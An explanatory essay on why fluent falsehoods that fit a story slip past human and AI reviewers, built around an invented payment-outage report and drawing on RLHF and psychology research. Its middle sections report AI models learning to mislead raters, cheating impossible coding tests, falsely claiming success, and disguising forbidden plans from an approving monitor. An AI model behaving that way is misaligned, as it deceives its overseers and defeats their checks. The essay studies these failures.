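# Why fluent, story-consistent falsehoods evade human and automated reviewers

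## What a reviewer must catch and how an error gets past

A story-consistent falsehood is a false statement that agrees with the account around it and often completes it. It is a problem for any reviewer, meaning a person or an AI system that must accept or reject a text or its claims, such as an editor with a manuscript, a juror with testimony, or an engineer with a report on a breakdown. Psychologists have studied for decades how people judge such accounts. The subject matters more now because AI systems write smoothly whether or not the content is true, and companies also use them as reviewers. Errors from AI systems do reach the courts. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin has found 2,334 cases that cite invented material, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

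### The payments report

In an invented example, an online shop's card payments fail, and an AI system writes the report on the failure. According to the report, a software update at 14:00 caused the failure, engineers removed the update at 15:10, and payments recovered. A reviewer at the shop has to approve the report and also has the server log, which lists every event on the shop's machines with its time.

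The report could contain either of two false sentences. One is "errors began minutes after the update" (the minutes-after claim), when the log shows the first error at 13:20, forty minutes before the update. The other is "engineers installed the update at 15:30" (the 15:30 claim), when the log shows 14:00. The minutes-after claim is what a reader would expect from the rest of the report. If the 15:30 claim were true, engineers would have removed the update twenty minutes before installing it, and many readers will notice that problem without opening the log.

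The false claim that the errors began minutes after the installation is easier to miss than a wrong installation time, and it does more damage. Correcting the installation time to 14:00 would leave the diagnosis intact, but the diagnosis depends on the errors having followed the installation. Software installed at 14:00 cannot have caused errors at 13:20, so whoever approves the report may close the case with the real fault still in the shop's systems.

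The reviewer in this example could be a machine, such as a large language model (LLM), an AI system that produces text piece by piece from patterns it has learned in a very large body of writing. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026) describes the use of LLM judges, which are LLMs that score or check other texts, usually against explicit criteria.

### Fluency and coherence

Fluency is the ease with which a reader takes in and understands a text. *Of fluency, beauty, and truth* (Schwarz, 2018), a survey of the research, lists clear print, simple wording, earlier exposure to the same material and consistency with the context as sources of fluency. They all produce much the same feeling, and people notice the feeling far better than they notice its source. *The Divided Tribes of Fluency* (Wänke and Undorf, 2024) reports that ease of grasping the meaning affects judgments of truth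 more than ease of seeing the words. A well-made report makes its meaning easy to grasp.

Coherence is how well the parts of an account fit together. Hastie and Pennington, psychologists who studied how jurors reach verdicts, divide coherence into completeness, consistency and plausibility in *Implications of the Story Model for the Trial Judge's Behavior*. An account is complete if it has all the parts a story should have, consistent if its parts do not contradict each other, and plausible if it resembles other events the reader knows about. The 15:30 claim makes the payments report inconsistent. The minutes-after claim does not affect the report's consistency. It makes the report more plausible, because updates often break things within minutes, and more complete, because without some statement about timing the report would give little reason to suspect the update.

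Fluency and coherence usually occur together, since a story without contradictions is easier to follow. But a polished report can still contain a contradiction, such as the 15:30 claim, and a clumsy one can be consistent throughout. Schwarz says a reader can judge coherence by comparing the statements with each other, which takes effort, or by how smoothly the text reads. Even a careful comparison would not help the reviewer at the shop catch the minutes-after claim, because that claim is consistent with the rest of the report and the evidence against it is in the log.

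### Counting what a reviewer catches

Two rates describe how well a reviewer does. The hit rate is the share of false claims that the reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of true claims that the reviewer wrongly flags:

hit rate = false claims flagged ÷ all false claims

false-alarm rate = true claims flagged ÷ all true claims

The pair comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists first developed to study the senses. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who oversee AI systems and have to spot inaccurate or unfair outputs. Both rates are necessary because a reviewer who flags every sentence has a hit rate of 100% but does not separate errors from correct sentences.

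Together the rates separate two things: how well a reviewer can tell true from false, and how willing the reviewer is to flag. A toy example in *The Application of Signal Detection Theory to Acceptability Judgments*, a paper on how people judge sentences, carries over to claims. Take a text with 25 false claims and 25 true ones. A reviewer flags 20 of the false claims and 10 of the true ones, for a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 40%. The usual measure of the ability to tell them apart is d′ ("d-prime"). To get it, one converts each rate into a position on the standard bell curve, written z, and subtracts:

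d′ = z(0.80) − z(0.40) = 0.842 − (−0.253) = 1.095

A second reviewer might flag 15 of the false claims and 5 of the true ones. The hit rate would be only 60%, but the false-alarm rate would be 20%, and d′ would be 0.253 − (−0.842), which is again 1.095. This reviewer misses twice as many falsehoods as the first but is just as good at telling true claims from false ones, and simply needs stronger evidence before flagging a claim.

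A smooth account could lower the hit rate for story-consistent errors in two ways. It could make a reviewer more lenient about the whole text, which would also reduce false alarms. Or it could hide only the falsehoods that fit, without reducing false alarms. Readers cannot tell which happened from a study that reports only hit rates. Relying on fit can even raise the false-alarm rate. If somebody adds the true sentence "the first error came at 13:20" to the payments report, a reviewer who judges by fit will flag it because it doesn't match the rest of the story.

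Research on misinformation often uses "hit" and "false alarm" the other way round. *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation*, for example, uses "hit" for a true item that a person accepts and "false alarm" for a false item that a person believes. Under the definitions above, a false item that a person believes is a miss.

### Three causes of a miss

Suppose the reviewer approves the payments report with the minutes-after claim in it. The reviewer may not have known that the claim was false, since someone who has no access to the log, or cannot read one, cannot check it. *Revisiting the Plausibility Effect in Remembering Truth and Falsity* cites research showing that readers assess new information immediately and involuntarily, typically by how plausible it seems. A reviewer who cannot check a false claim will therefore tend to accept it if it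 sounds right, rather than suspend judgment.

The reviewer may also not have checked. The log was one click away, but it was late, or the last forty reports were fine, or nobody at the shop minds much when a report turns out wrong. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* raises the prospect that people will stop checking facts if AI is right often enough. The article also cites a March 2026 paper on service workers who failed to validate AI-generated content, mainly because no one was paying attention to the errors. This neglect has nothing to do with the story, since a reviewer who opens no logs will not open one for the 15:30 claim either.

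The remaining cause is reassurance by fit. The reviewer has the log and can read it, and would have opened it if the sentence had looked odd. Because the sentence looked right, the reviewer either didn't open the log or skimmed it and missed the line at 13:20. There is reason to expect this, since Schwarz notes that people accept information more readily when it belongs to a broader framework that makes its parts coherent. Hastie and Pennington conclude that a story's consistency and plausibility sway jurors, who give too little weight to the credibility of the sources and the strength of the inferences. The reviewer at the shop would be making the same mistake by asking whether the timing makes sense but not where the AI system got it.

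A reviewer who generally neglects to check claims and one who skips a check because the claim fits the story can look identical from outside, since both may leave the log unopened. They differ in how they would treat a claim that clashed with the story. The first would let a false one through too, at least if only the log could expose it, while the second would not be reassured and so would have more reason to check.

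Pennycook and Rand (2021), in *The Psychology of Fake News*, give a similar list for false news. They link poor discernment of truth to a lack of careful reasoning and relevant knowledge, and to the use of shortcuts such as familiarity. The lists are not identical, because a headline can feel familiar with no story around it.

The remedy depends on why the reviewer misses the error. Access to the log helps a reviewer who does not know the facts, and more time, or a manager who cares about errors, helps one who does not check. Neither obviously helps a reviewer who has the log and the time but sees no reason to look.

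### Isolating the effect of fit

The effect of fit is how much the hit rate falls when a falsehood fits the story but is no harder to check, meaning that a reviewer would need the same kind of facts, from the same place, in about the same number of steps.

An experiment with the payments report could measure the effect of fit. Researchers would give 200 reviewers the log, after checking that they can read it. A random half would get the report with the minutes-after claim, and the other half would get the report with the 15:30 claim. Lack of knowledge could not explain a difference between the halves, because every reviewer would have the log and be able to read it. Random assignment would spread tired or careless reviewers over both halves. If 70 out of 100 flagged the 15:30 claim and 45 out of 100 flagged the minutes-after claim (the figures are invented), the effect of fit would be 25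 percentage points.

A critic could still object that the two sentences are not equally easy to check. A reviewer can match "15:30" against the log, while "minutes after" is vaguer and requires comparing two entries. A tighter experiment keeps the same sentence and the log entries that refute it, but changes the account around them. In a second report, a full database disk causes the failure at 13:15, and the 14:00 update is the engineers' first attempt at a repair. "Errors began minutes after the update" now contradicts the surrounding account, because it would mean the engineers tried to repair the fault before it appeared.

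Part of the gap in this design may come from the clash warning reviewers rather than from the fitting story reassuring them. Putting the same sentence in a bare list of claims, with no story for it to fit or contradict, would supply a baseline. If reviewers catch the error less often in the fitting report than in the list, the story itself makes the error harder to catch.

*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) reports an experiment with a similar structure on a small LLM, Minerva-7B. The researchers took 25 facts, wrote a matching falsehood for each, and presented every falsehood to the model in five different ways. The model went along with 18 of the 25 falsehoods when the wording presupposed them, and with between one and four under each of the other wordings. Because every wording was tested on the same facts, the gap can't be due to some facts being harder than others. Ignorance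 doesn't explain most of the errors either, because in 25 of the 29 the researchers could read the correct answer in the model's internal activity while its output stated the falsehood. The experiment tested only one small model and varied how a falsehood was presented, not how well it fit a story, so it is useful here mainly as a method to copy.

Outside the laboratory, errors seldom come in pairs that differ only in how well they fit the story, and those that fit well are often also harder to check. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) distinguishes errors that a reader can detect using only the surrounding text from errors that also require knowledge of the world. LLMs did well on the first kind. The 15:30 claim is of that kind, but the minutes-after claim can't be detected without the log. A reviewer who has only the report will therefore catch the 15:30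 claim and miss the other, even if a good fit with the story does not reassure them. The same problem arises in legal work. In *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, Hicks (2026) points out that a citation lookup exposes a case that does not exist, but only a careful read exposes a real case cited for a point it does not support. The misused case looks more like ordinary legal writing and also takes much longer to check, so if reviewers miss it more often, either fact could be the reason.

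A well-known puzzle comes closer to the ideal comparison. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people answer "two", although most of them can name Noah when asked directly. Schwarz adds that nobody would make this mistake if the name were Obama. This suggests that people miss an error they have the knowledge to catch because the wrong name fits the story. But Obama is also easier to rule out, since a person could reject that name without remembering Noah.

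A study of missed errors can show that fitting the story hides a falsehood only if its reviewers could have refuted the falsehoods that fit as easily as the ones that clashed. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people assessed AI answers over three rounds, and the common finding was that mistakes became harder to identify the more the language resembled understanding. Fit could explain that result, but the answers that read better may also have concerned more obscure facts, or assessors may have relaxed when the prose was good and checked nothing.

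## Why the errors that reach review tend to look right

Developers usually train AI systems on people's opinions of their answers. This training removes the mistakes that people notice far more effectively than the ones they overlook, so the errors that reach a reviewer tend to look right.

### How training selects errors

Once an LLM has learned to produce text, most developers train it further towards answers that human or machine raters prefer, which is called preference training. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters score or compare answers, developers train a second model (the reward model) to predict the raters' judgments, and the LLM then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

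In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish between whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time approves of it, and how the reward model scores it. Only the reward model's score drives the training. The LLM therefore learns to produce fewer of the wrong answers that raters spot, which score low, but training doesn't discourage the ones they miss, which score as well as right answers.

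Suppose a model writes 1,000 reports on failed payments, and 300 of them contain one false statement each. Half of these falsehoods clash with the story, like the 15:30 claim, and half fit it, like the minutes-after claim. Raters flag 80% of the clashing falsehoods and 40% of the fitting ones, and they wrongly flag 10% of the correct reports. They catch 180 of the 300 errors, a hit rate of 60%.

The developers then train the model to write more like the 750 reports that passed. Of those, 630 are correct, 30 contain a clashing error and 90 contain a fitting one. If the next 1,000 reports have the same mix, 840 will be correct, 40 will contain a clashing error and 120 a fitting one. Raters who are as good as before will catch 32 of the clashing errors and 48 of the fitting ones. The share of errors they catch drops to 50% because a smaller proportion of the errors are easy to spot.

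The shop is still better off if the model can replace bad reports with correct ones, since only 80 errors now get through, down from 120. But a model without access to the log can't learn when the errors began, though it can learn not to contradict itself. Suppose it still writes 300 false reports in every 1,000, with three that fit the story for every one that clashes with it. Then 150 errors get through, more than before the training.

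| | Clashing errors | Fitting errors | Caught | Missed | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 150 | 150 | 180 | 120 | 60% |
| After, if the model learns to be right more often | 40 | 120 | 80 | 80 | 50% |
| After, if it learns only to avoid contradictions | 75 | 225 | 150 | 150 | 50% |

A developer can't predict from the selection argument alone which of the two outcomes to expect. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how LLM evaluations fail, notes more generally that when a model improves on a stand-in for the real goal, its performance on the real goal may improve, stay flat or get worse, so someone has to measure it.

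Selection works the same way whether raters miss an error because they don't know enough to spot it, don't check it, or feel reassured because it fits the story. So finding many errors that look right does not prove that fitting the story reassures raters.

Raters' preferences may also be unreliable. In an experiment reported in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), researchers secretly swapped people's stated preferences between texts, and people failed to notice 91% of the swaps. Raters who miss such swaps may be easy to sway with good prose. However, unreliable ratings are not necessarily biased. Random mistakes slow all learning without favouring any kind of error, so training selects for a particular kind only if raters err in a consistent direction.

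Preference training can also make the detail and consistency that reviewers rely on weaker evidence that an account is true. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines a detective who believes Bob's alibi because it is detailed and consistent, and because Bob probably could not have made up such a good story. Without that belief about Bob, the detail and consistency would count for much less. A model with a lot of practice at writing detailed, consistent accounts can write them whether or not they are true.

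### The 2024 experiment and its flaws

Wen and colleagues tested the selection argument on people. They compared the output of two small LLMs before and after RLHF. One model answered questions about long stories, and the other solved programming problems. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Reviewers could consult the story and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, reviewers had ten minutes and could run the program on their own test cases.

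RLHF made people approve of the output more often but hardly changed how often it was correct. In the reading task, the share of wrong answers that people caught fell from 59% to 35% with a reward model built for the task, and from 53% to 30% with one built on general users' preferences. The share of incorrect programs they caught fell from 70% to 52%.

Neither harder questions nor lazier reviewing explains the fall. The researchers computed these rates only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Reviewers of the stories used the full three minutes in both cases, and reviewers of programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests for it.

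Before training, an argument might start by defending one answer and end by defending the other, which reviewers noticed easily. After training, the arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and their invented evidence was more convincing. This is close to reassurance by fit, although the researchers found it by reading examples and did not isolate its effect. The programs, however, became harder to read, which is almost the opposite of fluency, so reviewers relied on a few simple tests that the faulty programs passed.

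Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems with the training, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The code showed that the model had seen only the opening of each story during RLHF. By their estimate, 86–88% of these extracts did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model had not seen the stories, so it could reward an argument for sounding good but not for being right. When they supplied the full stories, switched to a newer LLM and made some smaller changes, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the study with human reviewers.

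In a reply included in the forum version of the critique, the original team argues that many developers cut long texts in this way, and that hiding the story from the reward model imitates people who have no time to check a long document. That may be a fair description of some training, but it narrows the finding. The experiment shows what RLHF can do when the model has little chance of finding the right answer and the reward model cannot recognise it. Consistent with this, when Wen and colleagues trained a model on actual correctness in the original paper, it got more answers right, and its wrong answers misled people far less often. Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they doubt that this experiment shows much about how strong the effect is in ordinary RLHF.

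### Measuring whether an explanation exposes an error

Many AI systems give a justification with an answer, and reviewers often have little else to judge the answer by. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) introduces error verifiability, a measure of how much a model's justification helps a rater tell right answers from wrong ones.

A rater first judges an answer without seeing any justification. This sorts the answers into four cells:

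- FP: the answer is wrong, and the rater accepted it.
- TN: the answer is wrong, and the rater rejected it.
- FN: the answer is right, and the rater rejected it.
- TP: the answer is right, and the rater accepted it.

A rater then judges the answers with the justifications in view. In each cell, *v* is the share of answers that the rater now judges correctly, and balanced verifiability is the plain average:

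*v*_bal = (*v*_FP + *v*_TN + *v*_FN + *v*_TP) ÷ 4

*v* is the hit rate for wrong answers and one minus the false-alarm rate for right answers. The averaging stops a rater from scoring well by trusting a model that is usually right. If a model answers 90% of questions correctly and the rater accepts everything, the rater is right 90% of the time, but *v*_bal is (0 + 0 + 1 + 1) ÷ 4 = 0.5, the same as for guessing.

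Zhu and colleagues applied this measure to seven models, using 200 questions from each of five benchmarks, two of mathematics problems and three of factual questions. The raters in all these comparisons were three small LLMs, not people.

Zhu and colleagues also followed two models through the stages of their training. The most striking result came from Tulu3.1-8B, a small open model, on school arithmetic problems. Preference training raised its accuracy from 66% to 82%. But of the wrong answers that had fooled raters when shown without a justification, the share that raters caught after reading one fell from 71.7% to 60.2%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that preference training made all the justifications more fluent, including those for wrong answers, which removed cues that raters could have used.

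That was the largest fall in this cell among the eight model-benchmark pairs. The cell fell in six of the eight, sometimes only slightly, while overall *v*_bal rose in six. The other published figures help explain this. In all eight pairs, among the answers that raters had first rejected without a justification, they caught fewer of the wrong ones and accepted more of the right ones. Much of the change therefore looks like leniency, with raters more willing to accept any answer, right or wrong. The arithmetic result goes beyond leniency, because the hit rate fell much further than the false-alarm rate.

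Harder questions could also have contributed. After preference training, Tulu got only about 36 of the 200 arithmetic problems wrong, and those were probably the difficult ones. The comparison between models has the same weakness. On MMLU, a benchmark of academic questions, raters caught 48% of the initially convincing wrong answers from the weak model OLMo2-7B and only 5% of those from the much stronger DeepSeek-V3. A strong model's mistakes may be hard to spot because its justifications are persuasive, or because the questions it gets wrong are also hard for the rater. Some of the strongest models made only three or four mistakes in total on the mathematics benchmarks, so their scores there mean very little.

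Better evidence about presentation comes from an experiment in which Zhu and colleagues told an LLM to rewrite justifications in a more formal style, in simpler language, or as numbered steps, while keeping the reasoning and final answers the same. On the arithmetic problems, all three styles made the initially convincing wrong answers harder to catch, for each of the three models tested. The share caught fell by 6 to 19 percentage points. The questions and wrong answers were the same before and after the rewriting, so question difficulty cannot explain the drop. On the other benchmarks, the results were mixed, and tidier prose sometimes helped raters.

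### What students did, and what helped

Zhu and colleagues also ran a small study with people, mainly to test whether LLM raters behave like human ones. Nineteen university students who had passed a screening test judged answers to 40 competition-style mathematics problems. Each student saw eight answers alone and eight with a justification, all to different problems. Their accuracy was 0.836 without justifications and 0.809 with them.

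With about 150 judgments in each condition, the gap comes to roughly four judgments, too few to show that justifications do harm. The result suggests only that justifications did not visibly help students who could already work through the problems. When the LLM raters had to reply at once, their scores rose from 0.550 on answers alone to 0.848 with justifications. In the conditions that the researchers chose for their main experiments, agreement between LLM raters and students was moderate, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This comparison covered only mathematics, so it does not show how people would have rated the factual answers.

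Two remedies consistently raised *v*_bal. For mathematics, the researchers gave an LLM several other attempts at the same problem, had it note where they disagreed, and had it rewrite the justification to state those doubts. This raised *v*_bal by 0.024 to 0.083, but the method did not work reliably for factual questions. For those, a stronger model checked each claim in the justification, and the rewrite included a visible note beside every claim that failed or that the model could not verify. This raised *v*_bal by 0.026 to 0.086.

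Both remedies give the rater information that was not in the original justification. Zhu and colleagues also tried making a model sound unsure when its confidence was low, but this helped little. Hedging every answer worked about as well as hedging only the doubtful ones, because the models' confidence was often a poor guide to whether they were wrong. Simplifying the language of the payments report, or adding "probably" to its minutes-after claim, would likewise not give the reviewer the fact that the first error came at 13:20.

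### When the account is a piece of research

If the shop's report is wrong, the shop will find out eventually, because the fault will come back. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) is about a case where waiting to find out could be catastrophic. Its subject is alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as their developers intend. Several proposals would have AI systems do more and more of this research, including the work used to judge whether the next, more capable system is safe. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, argue that the resulting safety assessment could be convincing and badly wrong even if no AI system is trying to sabotage it.

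Bowkis and colleagues begin their argument with tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed, such as deciding how far the results of an experiment on a small model apply to a much more powerful one. People wouldn't reliably recognise a good answer, so training an AI on their approval wouldn't reliably produce one. Human researchers get such questions wrong too, but the paper gives several reasons why errors in research done by AI would be harder to find.

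One reason reviewers miss AI errors is optimisation pressure, the term for the selection described above. Developers train AI systems on human approval far more directly than human researchers are trained on it, so the errors that remain will be concentrated among those that reviewers miss. Another reason is that AI systems make mistakes that people would not. For instance, an AI system doing research might name a test file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model being tested that the test is for scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of a hidden goal. A reviewer who looks for typical human slips might never think to check a file name.

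The evidence may also be less independent than it looks, because ten papers by copies of one AI system could share a blind spot. If each paper had a separate one-in-ten chance of being misleading, all ten would mislead only one time in ten billion, but if they all depend on one assumption with a one-in-ten chance of being false, they could all fail together one time in ten. The overall assessment could then be far too confident even if each paper were sound on its own terms. Some arguments for the safety of a very advanced system may also use concepts that no human can follow, so a reviewer could not find the mistake. The volume of AI research would make these problems worse by putting reviewers under pressure to read quickly.

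Bowkis and colleagues argue for this explanation but did not run an experiment to test it. The figures in their paper come from AI companies' own reports. On coding tasks that are impossible to complete honestly, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. These figures show that AI systems produce false success reports under pressure, but not that reviewers miss them, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that many current errors are fairly easy to catch. Some of their reasons are also stronger than others. Selection follows from how training works, provided that raters' mistakes are systematic. It is less certain that errors no human would make escape review, because they could just as well stand out, as a file called "scheming_test.py" would once somebody opened the folder.

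### Work that a measurement can judge

If approval is the problem, developers could score the work without relying on it. For example, they could compare every time stated in a payments report with the log. The minutes-after claim would then lower the model's score as much as the 15:30 claim, so training would not favour errors that fit the story.

Anthropic published a reply along these lines, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, in August 2026. Chen, Wen and Kirchner agree that automated researchers could be dangerous where flawed human judgment decides what counts as good work, but their own experiment used benchmarks to judge the work. AI systems devised training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in other models, such as deception and flattery, and a separate program scored the results. For all ten, models trained with the top-ranked method also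 did better than the untrained model on another benchmark that the AI systems had never seen.

The hidden benchmark matters because selection can favour errors that fool a measurement as well as errors that fool a person. Chen and colleagues found that methods developed against a single benchmark did not carry over to others, so they used several at once. Some of their benchmarks use an LLM to grade the answers, and good prose might sway it. Their monitoring flagged 39 of 1,601 methods for cheating. Most of these reran the same model in the hope of a lucky score, but eight tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the AI system that approved proposals. None of the disguised plans reached the top three on the leaderboard. The count of 39 leaves out any cheating that the monitor, itself an LLM, failed to recognise.

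Chen and colleagues say their results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise, the kind of research that worries Bowkis and colleagues. So the two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. They disagree mostly in emphasis, over how much of the important work a benchmark can score.

Carlsmith is hopeful that alignment research that can be checked will help with the research that is harder to check. People have a good record of judging research they can test by experiment or by formal methods such as mathematical proof. Their record is much weaker in areas like philosophy or forecasting the distant future, where they can only think and argue. A lot of alignment research is experimental, and Carlsmith argues that if AI systems could do this research well, they could run huge numbers of experiments on ways of judging the rest, including debates between AI systems.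 For example, researchers might keep a recent string theory result out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields could use the model to reach the same result.

A reader of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* objected on LessWrong that progress in AI capabilities eventually shows up in plain measures such as revenue, while alignment always depends on human judgment that may be faulty. Carlsmith's essay partly agrees, describing some alignment research as unusually hard to evaluate and mistakes in it as unusually damaging. The main question is whether a way of judging research that works on questions with known answers will also work on questions whose answers nobody can look up. The string theory test could show that a method works for string theory, but using it on a safety assessment would still require judging that the two cases are alike.

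## Reading a fluent text for false details

A reviewer can miss a false detail even when they know the correct one. Readers tend to overlook a wrong word that is close in meaning to the right one. They are also more likely to believe statements that are easy to read or that they have seen before, and they may find fewer faults in a story that absorbs them. Psychologists have studied each of these effects separately, and only some depend on how well a falsehood fits the account around it.

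### Wrong words that are nearly right

The question about Moses and the Ark comes from Erickson and Mattson, who published the first experiments on this kind of mistake in 1981. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* describes how they warned people that some questions might be distorted and impossible to answer, then included four with a wrong term. People answered as if the term were right 52.3% of the time, although they knew enough to spot the error. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion. It is a case of knowledge neglect, or failing to use knowledge one has.

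In a second experiment, people judged statements such as "Moses took two animals of each kind on the Ark" as true or false, and the rate fell to 26.5%. Judging truth may make people check a sentence more carefully, but the format also changed. A table of early studies by Buttner (2002) shows that the first experiment used a computer and allowed five seconds per question, while the second used a printed booklet. A third experiment put questions in a booklet, and the rate for the ordinary ones was 35.8%. Against this fairer comparison, the benefit of a true-or-false task looks much smaller.

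When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, most people don't notice that the question should name Noah. According to Song and Schwarz (2008), in *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, the best-supported explanation is that people read in two passes. They first compare the sentence roughly with what they know. Moses and Noah are both Old Testament figures who received commands from God involving water, so the match is good enough and most people move on. Only a poor match, such as the name Obama, prompts a second, careful pass.

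Song and Schwarz cite earlier experiments in which people still sometimes answered a question as if the wrong name in it were correct, even after researchers told them that the text might be distorted or asked them to look for distortions. This suggests that people aren't just noticing the wrong name and politely answering the question they think the speaker meant, because then either instruction should have stopped the mistake.

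Suppose the reviewer at the shop read the log an hour before the payments report arrived. The minutes-after claim mentions an update and a run of errors on the same afternoon, and the reviewer remembers both. On the two-pass account, the reviewer could accept the claim because of that rough match, without recalling that the errors came first. The reviewer is more likely to recheck the 15:30 claim, because it contradicts the rest of the report.

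People also neglect their knowledge when they read texts longer than trivia questions. Elizabeth Marsh, Lisa Fazio and other psychologists have planted false claims in short stories. In one story, a character wants to cross "the Atlantic, the world's largest ocean". In a later quiz, people who had read the false version were more likely to give the false answer than people whose story did not name the ocean. Warning readers that the stories contained errors did not prevent this. When Fazio and Marsh presented the stories more slowly to give readers more time to think, readers repeated more of the false claims.

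These quizzes measure what people pick up from a story, not whether they would have flagged an error while reading. The planted facts also have little to do with the plot, since the character could long to cross any ocean. So the experiments show that people can neglect what they know when they read a story, but they do not measure whether errors are harder to notice when they fit the story.

### Ease of reading and repetition

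Ease of reading can make a statement seem true even when there is no story for it to fit. Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, showed 229 students 32 statements that placed a city in a country, such as "Osorno is in Chile". Some were in colours that stood out from the white background, like dark blue or red, and others in fainter colours, like yellow. Students judged the fainter statements true about half the time, as they would by guessing, and the clearer ones true more often.

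The effect was small, at about 0.13 standard deviations. If judgments follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen clear statement would seem truer than a randomly chosen faint one about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The effect may also be unreliable. In *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, Aktepe and Heck (2025) ran two online experiments based on a later study of colour contrast. People read the high-contrast statements faster but did not judge them true more often. When Aktepe and Heck combined their results with the published ones, the effect looked less robust than psychologists had thought.

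The evidence on repetition is much stronger. In a typical experiment, people first read a list of statements and rate how interesting each one is. Later they judge the truth of those statements mixed with new ones, and they tend to rate the old ones as truer. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for the tendency of small studies to report large effects, it estimated the effect at 0.37 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.30 to 0.44. By the same bell-curve reasoning, a repeated statement would seem truer than a new one about 60% of the time.

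The size of the effect varied a lot between studies, and few of them involved a task like reviewing a report. Henderson, Westwood and Simons (2021) found in *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect* that most studies used trivia statements and easily recruited Western participants. A professional reviewer has more reason to be careful than a student judging trivia for course credit.

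Clear print helps every sentence on the page, whether or not it fits the story, but repetition mostly helps the main claims, because those are the ones a report normally repeats. The payments report might say in its summary, timeline and conclusion that the errors followed the update, but it would need to give the installation time only once. The minutes-after claim would then benefit from both repetition and fit, so a study comparing it with the 15:30 claim would have to keep the number of mentions equal.

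Repetition seems to make claims more believable at least partly by making people lenient. *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect* used response times to estimate how people decide. People read repeated questions faster and leaned towards "true" from the start. One analysis, which included reading time, suggested that they also built up evidence for "true" faster.

### Whether knowledge protects a reader

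In *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015), Fazio and colleagues reported that repetition made false statements seem truer even to people who knew the facts. Psychologists had long assumed that repetition sways people only when they don't know the answer. Fazio and colleagues explained the result with a model in which people can judge a statement by how easily it reads before they consult their knowledge. In a rival model, people consult their knowledge first and rely on ease of reading only if nothing comes to mind.

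The difference matters to anyone who relies on expert reviewers. Let *K* be the chance that a person retrieves the relevant knowledge, *F* the chance that they accept a statement because it is easy to read, and *G* the chance that they guess "true" when they have nothing else to go on. The two models give different chances of accepting a false statement:

ease first: *F* + (1 − *F*)(1 − *K*)*G*

knowledge first: (1 − *K*)[*F* + (1 − *F*)*G*]

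Suppose an expert retrieves the right fact 90% of the time and guesses "true" half the time when neither knowledge nor ease of reading decides the answer. Suppose also that repetition raises *F*, the probability of answering "true" because a statement reads easily, from 0.2 to 0.3. If the expert relies on ease before checking knowledge, the chance of accepting a falsehood rises from 24% to 33.5%. If the expert relies on ease only when knowledge fails, the chance rises only from 6% to 6.5%.

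More recent work supports the knowledge-first model. *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) refitted both models to seven earlier datasets, after adjusting the knowledge-first model because knowledge is harder to use for rejecting a falsehood than for confirming a truth. Neither model was clearly better. The researchers then had 198 people judge true statements, plausible falsehoods and implausible falsehoods. Repetition raised acceptance by 0.37 standard deviations for the truths, 0.25 for the plausible falsehoods and 0.17 for the implausible ones. The knowledge-first model fitted these results well and the ease-first model fitted them badly.

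In a second experiment, 126 students read a short fact, either relevant or irrelevant, before each statement. For example, a relevant fact for "Helicopter is an airplane without an engine" might be that helicopters need fuel and gliders do not. Students were much better at telling true from false after a relevant fact. The knowledge-first model again fitted better, though not perfectly. Under that model, relevant facts would be expected to shrink the effect of repetition, but they did not.

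Experts are probably safer than Fazio and colleagues feared, as long as they recall the relevant fact. In the first experiment, participants presumably recalled it more readily when the falsehood was implausible. Falsehoods that fit their story are usually plausible, so expertise may give reviewers less protection against the errors they most need help catching.

### Absorption in a story

People who are caught up in a story may also become less critical of it. The psychologists Melanie Green and Timothy Brock call this state transportation and describe it as a merging of attention, imagery and feeling. Transportation differs from the story model of jury decisions, since a juror can build a story from the evidence without getting lost in it.

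In Experiment 2 of *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (Green and Brock, 2000), 69 students read "Murder at the Mall", a true account of a psychiatric patient who kills a young girl. They then filled in a questionnaire on how absorbed they had been. At the end of the session, they went back over the text and circled "false notes", anything that contradicted a fact or did not make sense. The more absorbed half circled an average of 4.13 false notes, compared with 10.52 for the less absorbed half.

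Green and Brock had not planted any errors, so they had no list of falsehoods to score the circles against. Because the story was true, many of the circles may have been false alarms. The absorbed students could have been worse at spotting errors, or less inclined to circle sentences that were fine.
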